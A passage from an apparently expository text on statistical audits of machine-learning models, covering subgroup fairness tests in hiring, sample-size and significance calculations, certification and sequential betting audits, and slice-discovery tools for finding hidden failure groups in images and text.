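| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
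| Further recommendations if those positions had matched the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Pooling hides such gaps because results for different positions can offset one another. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The first job's model recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.67. The second recommends 60 Black applicants and 50 white ones. Together they recommend 50% of Black and 55% of white applicants, so the pooled ratio is 0.91, even though Black applicants for the first job remain at a large disadvantage.

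Grouping the positions by occupation was still too coarse. The ratio fell below 0.8 in only one occupational group, architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Dividing applicants by race and sex together seems at first to reveal much more adverse impact than dividing them by either alone. Only 0.56% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, and 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. The equivalent figures were 43.84% for Black women and 35.43% for Black men.

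But the overall selection rates were 53.0% for Black women and 52.0% for Black men, close to the 52.5% for both together. At least part of the increase comes from how the impact ratio is calculated. It compares each group with the most selected one, and the highest rate tends to be higher when there are more and smaller groups, partly by chance. Bommasani and colleagues describe the disparities as similar to those by race alone. The important second attribute in this case was the job.

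The findings concern only one vendor with an unusual method, and Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants would have done the jobs well. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not by itself show that an employer broke the law.

### Applicants with no recorded race

Race is missing for about 60% of the applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to infer the missing data, and they had no names to infer it from. They tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so the test for Black applicants covers 772 of the 1,746 positions.

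As a result, they expect their count of affected people and positions to be too low. Any single ratio, however, could be too high if Black applicants who did badly in the games were less likely to state their race, or too low if this were true of white applicants instead. No one could tell from the recorded data which had happened.

Reading the files would not solve this problem, because a reader would not know the missing applicants' race either. Someone has to collect the information, and a company may prefer not to. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own results may discourage vendors from collecting or sharing it.

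### Applicants rejected everywhere

The study also found that the models rejected some people for every position they applied to, a harm that no comparison of groups would reveal. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten, although only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 20 people. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each position had rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of those with four applications and 0.02% of those with ten would have been rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, built from each position's own rejection rate, and the real figures were significantly above that too.

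One reason is that the company kept applicants' game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, and 42 models served more than one employer. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere was close to what it would be if the companies had decided independently.

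Some other models would have recommended the people shut out. When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, even the least successful got recommendations from 52 of them. But applicants can't apply everywhere. In a simulation where they applied to a realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed ten.

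A subgroup audit does not show how many people are rejected by every employer. Suppose ten employers each accept half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, so every impact ratio is 1.0. If their decisions are independent, about one applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, half of the applicants are rejected by all ten. The audit results are the same in both cases.

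### Finer audits or manual inspection

The audit that passed pymetrics' models was automated, but so was the one that found the problem. Bommasani and colleagues split the data by position and recomputed the same ratio, without reading any applications. Manual inspection would have been a poor alternative because each application consisted of measurements from games, and a reader could hardly tell from these who had been wrongly rejected. Someone working for one employer also could not have seen that an applicant had failed at nine others, whereas a program can count each person's rejections across employers.

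The case supports finer audits over a return to reading files, but it gives less support to running those audits without people who understand the setting. The decision to compare applicants job by job came from reading the employment guidelines, and the count of people rejected everywhere came from a theory about what happens when many employers share a vendor. A search program could have compared applicants by position, but only if someone had put position in the table. No search over groups would have led anyone to follow individuals from one employer to the next.

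## How much data a verdict on a group needs

Once an auditor has chosen the groups, the test data must include enough cases from each to distinguish a real difference from chance. The argument's third premise assumes that they do. An audit can mistakenly flag a group that the model treats no worse than others, or pass a group that the model serves badly. The significance level of a test limits the risk of a false flag. At the usual 5% level, a group with no real disadvantage has a 5% chance of being flagged. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, so a test with 80% power detects that gap four times out of five.

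Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases this takes. If the auditor compares two groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and takes *n* cases from each, then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the error rates vary from sample to sample. If the error rate is 10% in the group and 2% elsewhere, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1096 / 0.0064, or about 135 cases from the group and 135 from elsewhere.

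| Group's error rate (2% elsewhere) | Cases needed from each | Random cases needed if the group is 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 4,400 |
| 10% | 135 | 13,500 |
| 5% | 586 | 58,600 |
| 4% | 1,139 | 113,900 |

Someone has to supply a correct answer for each of these cases. The last column is slightly too high, because a random sample that large also includes thousands of cases from outside the group, which make the estimate of the comparison rate almost exact. The 10% row therefore needs only about 111 cases from the group and 11,100 in all. An auditor who can pick cases by group needs far fewer. Singh and colleagues show that it is best to split the sample in proportion to how much each group's results vary, which here means 162 cases from the group with more errors and 76 from elsewhere.

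Some measures need more data than others. In the earlier hiring example, the false negative rate depends only on the suitable applicants, who were 35 of the 100 applicants in group B. To get 135 suitable applicants from group B, an auditor would need about 386 applicants from that group. Singh and colleagues found that, for a model that predicts income from US census data, comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing selection rates.

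### Groups too small for a verdict

The reviewer who read 1,000 random outputs in an earlier example saw about ten from the small group. One error among those ten is weak evidence that the group's error rate is above 2%, since a group with a 2% rate would produce at least one error 18% of the time. Two errors would be significant at the 5% level, but a group with a 10% error rate produces two or more errors in ten outputs only 26% of the time. The test therefore has 26% power, whether a person or a program counts the errors.

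Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens for selection rates. If a tool rejects 40% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least eight rejections to count as disadvantaged at the 5% level. If the tool rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to count as disadvantaged, even if all of them are rejected. A 5% test for both unusually high and unusually low rates has a cut-off of 2.5% in each direction, and a tool that rejected this group at the same 90% rate as everyone else would reject all 35 members about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

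Fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule ignore group size. Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants from a large group. If it selects three out of ten from a small group, the impact ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails, although an unbiased tool would select three or fewer 17% of the time. If it selects 45% of another group of 10,000, the ratio is 0.9 and the tool passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large between groups of that size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes this pattern as false alarms in small groups and missed detections in large ones.

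*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A gap of 12 percentage points with an interval from 2 to 22 scores 2, and the same gap with an interval from −3 to 27 scores zero. A score of zero can mean either that the model treats the group equally or that the group is too small to tell.

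### KAISEN

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) examines how often an audit of medical models runs into this limit. All three authors list a high school as an affiliation, and Roy also lists MIT. All the patients are simulated, so the results show how an audit behaves and are not evidence about disparities in any hospital.

They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and audited a model's predictions by 15 attributes, including age, race and income. For each attribute they measured the largest gap between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates. They then turned the sample-size formula around to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a test would detect with 80% power:

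minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group, and 0.3 is an assumed rate. For age, *n* averaged 30, which gives 2.8 × √(0.42/30), or 0.33. The table shows averages over the 16 diseases.

| Attribute | Largest gap | Patients with the disease in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
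|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | not tested |
| Income | 0.51 | 12 | 0.52 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

Roy and colleagues argue that the non-significant gap between age groups does not show that the model treats them alike, because the audit could reliably detect only gaps about three times as large. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had nine patients with the disease, while the smallest food-security group had 123. For groups defined by both race and insurance, the minimum detectable effect is more than 1, but a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. The median group had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured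 Black patients, had 30.

Roy and colleagues call 12 of the 15 attributes underpowered because the measured gap was smaller than the minimum detectable effect. That seems too pessimistic, as seven of those 12 were significant for all 16 diseases. The formula uses only the smallest group's size and assumes that the comparison group is no larger, so it gives a rough warning, not a firm limit. It was still better than the raw gap at predicting which attributes would be significant, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.56.

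The study also found that an audit can miss a disparity for reasons unrelated to sample size. KAISEN includes a diagnostic meant to distinguish gaps caused by the model from gaps caused by wrong labels. It classified all 144 test cases correctly when the researchers specified the relevant input columns. When they specified unrelated columns, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs where the model was at fault and attributed the problem to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in the output showed that it had examined the wrong columns.

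### Correcting for many comparisons

An auditor who tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level should expect about 50 false flags even if the model treats every group alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the auditor flags a group only if its p-value (the chance of a gap at least that large when there is no real difference) is below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The chance of any false flag across all 1,000 groups is then at most 5%.

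In the sample-size formula, the correction for a thousand groups replaces 1.96 with 4.06. To detect an error rate of 10% against 2%, the auditor then needs about 410 cases from each group instead of 135. If a group is 1% of the data, getting 410 cases from it takes about 41,000 random cases. With a million groups, the auditor would need about 680 cases from each, so testing a thousand times as many groups raises the number needed per group by only about two-thirds. The greater difficulty is that finer groups have fewer members.

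The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's. It allows some false flags but limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that were flagged by chance. The auditor ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*, and flags the groups with the *k* smallest p-values. Suppose an audit of ten groups gives 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.2. Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.005, so it flags one group. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, because the fourth value is below 4 × 0.005 = 0.020 and every later value is above its own threshold.

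The number of cases saved depends on how many groups fail. If the procedure flags 50 of 1,000 groups, its cut-off is 0.0025, and about 256 cases per group are enough to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 2%. If only one group fails, the cut-off is close to Bonferroni's.

The choice of test also affects power. In simulations by Debelak, a permutation test, which compares the real gap with gaps in randomly shuffled data, almost never detected moderate effects. FairTree's running-total test detected some of them in the same data.

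### Flagging a group and certifying it

The model may still serve an unflagged group badly. To certify a group, an auditor has to show that any gap is below some tolerance, which requires a different test. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides methods for both tasks. When flagging, the auditor starts by assuming that the gap is within the tolerance and looks for evidence against it. When certifying, the auditor starts by assuming that the gap is too large and issues a certificate only if the data rule that out. Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flags, they control only the false discovery rate, using Benjamini–Hochberg.

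Their method for certification gives a bound for every group at once. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the test data with replacement, so some cases can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the result for every group and records the largest departure from the original results, after rescaling so that tiny groups do not dominate. Repeating this hundreds of times, a technique called the bootstrap, shows how large the worst chance error is likely to be. The program sets the margins for all groups using the value that the largest departure stays below in 95% of the repetitions, with wider margins for smaller groups. Unlike Bonferroni, the bootstrap takes advantage of the fact that chance errors in overlapping groups tend to rise and fall together, because those groups share many cases.

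In one example, Cherian and Candès tested a model that predicted a range for each case, which was supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The input was a number between 0 and 5, and they used 4,000 test cases to check 1,275 overlapping input intervals. They could say with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time on every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time on every interval of length 2. The same confidence level applies even if an auditor picks an interval only because its results seem odd.

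They also applied both methods to COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. Using records of 6,781 defendants, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average. They also certified the toolmaker's claim that a high-risk mark was no less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones. Among defendants marked as high risk, Black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants.

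Certification takes a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified 14.5% of the intervals that deserved it with 100 test cases and 71% with 1,600. The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In another simulation, the chance of a false certificate was supposed to be 10%, but it was 17% with 400 cases and 9.5% with 1,600. Singh and colleagues' formula can also be used for certification if the difference in error rates is replaced with the tolerance minus the true gap. If a group and everyone else both have an error rate of 2%, showing that the gap is below two percentage points takes about 770 cases from each, and showing that it is below one point takes about 3,080.

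Some methods issue certificates on much weaker grounds. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is faster than the bootstrap and gives more accurate intervals. But the method issues a "certificate of fairness" whenever the data fail to show that any gap differs from zero, so a model earns the certificate more easily when the auditor collects less data. With ten cases from the group with a 10% error rate, the simple test described earlier would miss the problem 74% of the time.

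### Auditing by betting

These methods need a sample size fixed in advance. People who test AI systems often try 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go what to test next and when to stop. Ordinary p-values do not allow for this, because an auditor who recalculates after every case and stops at the first value below 0.05 will eventually flag even a sound model. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that remain valid however auditors choose groups and whenever they stop.

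They test two hypotheses. The null hypothesis about the model is that it meets a target accuracy on every group above a minimum size (5% of inputs in their experiments). Rejecting it shows that some group fails to meet the target. The null hypothesis about the auditor is that the auditor's search will settle on failing groups within a budget of *m* cases. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

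To test the model's null, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the model. Before each bet the auditor picks a group, using anything learned so far, and draws a case from it at random. The score on that case multiplies the stake by the probability of that score under a chosen lower accuracy, divided by its probability under the target accuracy. Take a target of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.7:

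- a failure multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3
- a success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78

If the model's accuracy on the group is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the auditor can expect no gain. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor can expect a loss. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis that accuracy is at least 90%, at the 5% level, as soon as the stake reaches 20. Three straight failures are enough, since they raise the stake to 3, 9 and then 27. Three failures and one success are also enough, since they bring the stake to 21, but a second success would leave it at 16.

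The auditor needs about 20 cases on average if the model is right 70% of the time on the chosen group, and about 160 if it is right 80% of the time. At 85%, the group still misses the target, but the stake tends to shrink because the alternative of 70% is too far from the true accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore also offer versions that adjust the alternative as scores come in and hold back part of the stake in case the auditor needs time to find the right group.

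The auditor has only one stake and moves it between groups, so the threshold stays at 20 however many groups there are. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies an auditor who watches every group at once, with a separate stake on each. With 1,000 groups, the Bonferroni threshold is 20,000, and a group would need ten straight failures to reach it with the same bets. Bharti and colleagues show that multiplying the stakes together can be much faster when many groups fail. If five stakes reach 2 and the other 995 stay at 1, the product is 32, which is above 20. When only a few groups fail, however, losses on the others can cancel the gains. The product also shows only that at least one group fails, not which.

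All of this depends on drawing the test cases at random. A tester who writes three trick questions and gets three wrong answers has found three errors, but has not shown that the model fails on any group making up 5% of its use. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that when a language model generates the test cases, the results apply to its version of the population, which may over-represent some cases and leave out others.

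### When a pass means something

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before the budget runs out. Until then, an auditor about to find a failing group may have seen the same results as one who never will. Once the budget is used up, the bets reverse. With a target of 0.9 and an alternative of 0.95, each success then multiplies the stake by 1.06 and each failure halves it. The stake reaches 20 after 56 straight successes, on top of the cases already used in the search, while three straight failures are enough to reject the model's null.

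Even then, the model has passed only one auditor's search. For a pass to certify the model as a whole, a further theorem requires the auditor's strategy to be consistent, meaning that if any failing group of the minimum size exists, the groups the auditor picks will eventually be failing ones. Random sampling combined with a program that learns to predict where the model errs can meet this condition. But the theorem applies as the budget grows without limit, and it doesn't give a sufficient budget for a particular model. Zhou and colleagues warn against general claims of robustness after a weak audit and repeat other researchers' concern that badly designed testing can become "security theater".

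Their experiments used 448 difficult science questions and simulated models that met the 85% target in biology and physics but fell short in chemistry by different amounts. One auditor trained small neural networks on the text of the questions, updated them after every answer and sampled where they predicted errors. It found the failure far more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, which often passed models that were failing in chemistry. An auditor told where the failure was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated model had no failing group, all the auditors usually passed it, though the better ones needed more cases because they kept finding its weakest areas.

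In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a language model that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but its accuracy across 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The learning auditor was not given the categories, yet it sampled the least accurate ones most often. The result is encouraging, but it comes from 81 notes from one project, and people had already labelled all of them.

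One failing group is enough to refute the claim that a model works for everyone, and a good guess about where to look reduces the data needed to prove the failure. This helps manual inspection as much as automated audits. A doctor who suspects that the model misreads notes about housing could draw 20 such notes at random, score them and track the stake on paper. A clean result is equally hard to interpret with either method. By the rule of three, 30 correct outputs from one group leave an error rate of nearly 10% plausible for that group, and they provide no evidence about unsampled groups.

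## Finding failing groups that no one has labelled

The searches described so far can find only groups defined by recorded attributes, but photographs, X-rays and free text often have few or none. For such data, premise 2 depends on whether software can find a failing group from the images or texts themselves.

The best-known example concerns collapsed lungs, which can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube that is visible on a chest X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a model that checks X-rays for 14 conditions and had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and recalculated the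 results.

| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of collapsed lungs in the test set | 80% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share of the model's alarms that were correct | 90% | 60% |

The overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, and the model did much worse on those still in danger. An audit by age, sex and race would not have separated patients with drains from those without.

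Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification. A single label covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately, and the model handles some of them much worse than others. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that differ in density and position. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the attributes developers have recorded.

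### Lists, error reviews and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden groups. One is schema completion, in which experts list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test data accordingly. A radiologist did this for a hip fracture detection model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of a less common type. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for similar labelling by patient group, medical characteristics and scanning equipment. However, the labelling takes a lot of work and protects only against failures that the experts thought of. New treatments and diseases can also make the list out of date.

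Error auditing is a form of manual inspection in which someone reads the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern. This is how the radiologist found the problem with drains. It needs no list of groups, and people have to label only the groups that look suspicious. But it depends on the reader noticing the pattern, and a rare, dangerous kind of case may produce too few errors for a pattern to show.

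In clustering, software does the first step by grouping similar cases and comparing the clusters' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung images, grouping them by the model's internal representation of each image. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. Anyone comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference.

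The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The model was poor at recognising degenerative joint disease as abnormal, with an AUC of 0.76 compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities. But the disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so someone comparing the clusters would have seen little difference. Even when clustering works, a person has to look at the clusters and identify what the images in each have in common.

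### How slice discovery works

Later programs combine the clustering with a search for errors, and some also write the description. Researchers call this slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), one of the most widely used methods, has three steps.

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images get similar lists. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. CLIP also produces embeddings for phrases, and a photograph of a snowy street ends up close to the words "snowy street".
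2. **Slice.** The program clusters the images by their embedding, their correct label and the tested model's prediction, all at once. A cluster therefore tends to contain images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way, such as pictures of empty sky that it labels as birds.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the most common class in it. From thousands of candidate phrases, it picks the one closest to what remains.

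In the second step, the program chooses the clusters that make the data most likely. For an image with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and predicted label *ŷ*, the likelihood is a sum over the clusters *S*:

Σ P(*S*) × P(*z* | *S*) × [P(*y* | *S*) × P(*ŷ* | *S*)]^γ

The weight γ sets how much the clustering depends on the model's errors relative to the images' appearance. If γ is small, the images in a cluster look alike, but the model may get most of them right. If γ is large, a cluster may contain many errors that have nothing else in common.

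d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, use the tested model's own final layer as the embedding and do not try to sort all the data. Their program looks for the region of the embedding where the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, is highest. It then discounts the errors in that region and searches again. Someone has to choose a minimum size for the region. At 0.1% of the data the results were hard to describe, and at 10% they included too many cases that the model handled well, so the researchers settled on 2% for images.

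D’Eon and colleagues tried Spotlight on a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Five searches found side views, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The data set had labels for age and race but none for pose or lighting, so an ordinary subgroup audit could have found only some of these. They recommend using Spotlight in addition to audits of known groups.

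*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which also starts from the tested model's own embedding but compresses it to two dimensions. It then adds the model's confidence as a third coordinate and clusters the results. Clustering is usually easier in fewer dimensions, and people can look at a two-dimensional map.

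### How many known failures the programs recover

To measure how much these programs miss, researchers need models whose failures they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, a model did badly on a known slice because the slice was rare, because the model had learned a misleading correlation, or because many of the slice's labels were wrong. Domino recovered the slice in 36% of the tests, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of failure. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security.

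Plumb and colleagues planted failures by training models on wrong labels for chosen groups. They did this first with simple computer-generated images of shapes and then with ordinary photographs.

| Method | Planted failures found, generated images | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

For the generated images, Plumb and colleagues counted a failure as found if the program's clusters together covered at least 80% of the affected group. They included only clusters with at least 80% of their images in that group. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%, but the programs still found fewer failures.

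The programs did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged two affected groups into one cluster. With photographs, they also did worse on narrow groups such as elephants with people than on broad ones such as zebras. Both results weaken the claim that audits can replace inspection, since a real model may have many failures and the groups are often narrow. Users also can't easily adjust the settings to suit their model, because they don't know which failures the program should find.

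Finding no clusters through slice discovery is weak evidence that a model has no hidden failures. When the program does return a cluster, someone has to interpret it correctly.

### Can people interpret the clusters?

The experiment by Johnson and colleagues, introduced at the start, tested this directly. The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study used five kinds: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices, and the researchers drew four more sets at random from the model's errors, making 60 slices in all.

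Each participant saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 images, described a group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that matched. Three people saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for images matching each description and found enough to test 136 of the hypotheses, with at least 15 images for each. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

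| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses written | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hypotheses tested | 51 | 41 | 44 |
| Correct | 18 (35%) | 20 (49%) | 32 (73%) |
| Images out of 20 that matched the description, on average | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

(The counts for each method follow from the published percentages and standard errors.)

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study was too small to show whether PlaneSpot helps. Distinguishing 49% from 35% with 80% power would take about 190 hypotheses per method, by the sample-size formula in the previous section. Participants who saw slices from the two programs also more often described groups too rare to check, so those hypotheses went untested. If all the untested hypotheses were wrong, the success rates would be 30% for random errors, 33% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino.

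The random errors represent naive manual inspection. Nearly two-thirds of the testable patterns that people reported from them were wrong, which is a poor result for inspection. But the same people read the same number of images in all three conditions, and only the way of choosing the images changed, so the study did not compare software with people. The results support letting software choose which images people read.

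It was also a weak form of inspection, because participants could not look at more images or check a hunch, and some said they wanted to. By contrast, the radiologist who noticed the missing drains knew what a drain meant for the patient, and the team could test the idea on the whole dataset.

Participants also often disagreed. All three described the same group, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three described different groups for 30%. A company that gives each cluster to a single reviewer could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the reviewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use this variety by discussing several explanations for the same slice.

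### Why a convincing cluster can mislead

In the experiment, clusters whose images all showed the same thing were no better as evidence than mixed ones. The number of images that matched a participant's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all tested hypotheses from the two programs.

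An example from Plumb and colleagues shows how seeing only a model's errors can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a model is right on 450 of 500 photographs of zebras with people, or 90%. A program designed to find errors may return 20 of the 50 it got wrong. A reviewer who sees only those 20 concludes that the model cannot handle such scenes. But if the model is also right on 90% of other zebra photographs, it does no worse when people are present.

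Examining the 20 images more carefully would not reveal the mistake, because the description fits all of them. As with the snowy stop signs in the first section, someone also has to count the photographs that the model got right. A slice discovery program therefore only suggests a possible failing group, and confirming it requires an ordinary subgroup audit.

The way a program forms its clusters can also exaggerate the gaps it reports. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues formed clusters on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. They adapted Domino to work without correct labels, so that it could also sort cases from a system already in use. For a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, most clusters had an accuracy of about 90%, but some were below 60%, lower than any group defined by recorded attributes.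 The clusters did not correspond to sex, age or ethnicity, so a demographic audit would probably have missed them.

Their most extreme result, a cluster of 738 skin lesion images with an accuracy of only 5%, needs more caution. Of these lesions, 721 were harmless. The program gave heavy weight to the model's own predictions when it formed the clusters. Malignant lesions are so rare in these data that even a useful model would be wrong most of the time when it predicted malignancy. A cluster made up mainly of such predictions would therefore have low accuracy even if the images had nothing else in common.

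### Checking a description with a language model

Testing a description requires finding the cases that match it, which Johnson and colleagues did partly by hand. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) use language models to find the matching cases, a method they call semantic slicing. The user types a criterion, such as "Muslim", and the program, SemSlicer, turns it into a yes-or-no question. A strong language model can supply a few worked examples, and a cheaper one then answers the question for every text in the data set.

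A keyword search would miss many relevant texts. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer list of terms, which the researchers wrote after studying many of the reviews, found 65%. The researchers estimate that labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion costs between $0.26 and $9.56 with SemSlicer, compared with $432 with crowdworkers.

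The labels are far from perfect. Yang and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of selected texts that match with the share of matching texts that the program selects. In the best setup, in which a person edited the instructions, F1 averaged 76% over 26 slices but was only 11% for comments that mention men. Even so, SemSlicer correctly identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse. It also raised one false alarm, on hate-speech test cases about gay people, where labelling errors made a model's accuracy look like 64% instead of 71%.

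Semantic slicing makes a suspicion much less work to check, but a person or program still has to come up with it. A program can also help someone who has found one error to find similar ones. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London. The program could suggest other errors that might fit the same pattern, such as a wrong answer about whether Paris is north of Ulaanbaatar, and a person would confirm or reject each one.

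In a test of the idea on online comments that people had already labelled, a few hundred confirmations were enough to pick out comments about women or Christians accurately. For vaguer groups, such as comments that readers had marked as "sad", a simple version of the method improved little with fewer than 1,000 confirmations.

### Language models that propose the groups

Recent methods also automate guessing which groups might fail. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Apple, describes a system for finding the weaknesses of object detectors. A language model first lists conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. A second model, which can interpret images, describes objects in a sample of the test photographs, and the language model turns recurring features into more conditions. The second model then scores how well each object in the test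 set fits each condition. The system keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises.

This last step guards against the zebra problem because the program also scores objects that the detector got right. The hypothesis that detectors confuse dumpsters with trucks passed this test, but one about very distant cars failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

The system produced 102 hypotheses. A language model compared them with a list of known failures and judged that 74% were relevant and that together they covered 90% of the list. A rival method that combines simple tags, such as "bicycle" and "hidden", produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the list.

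These are strong results, but the list came from manual inspection. Three experienced researchers had studied the detectors' errors and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these and to 21 more for a related task. The team then removed all unmatched errors from the benchmark. The 90% is therefore a share of the failures that people had already noticed, and the benchmark could not credit the system for finding a new one.

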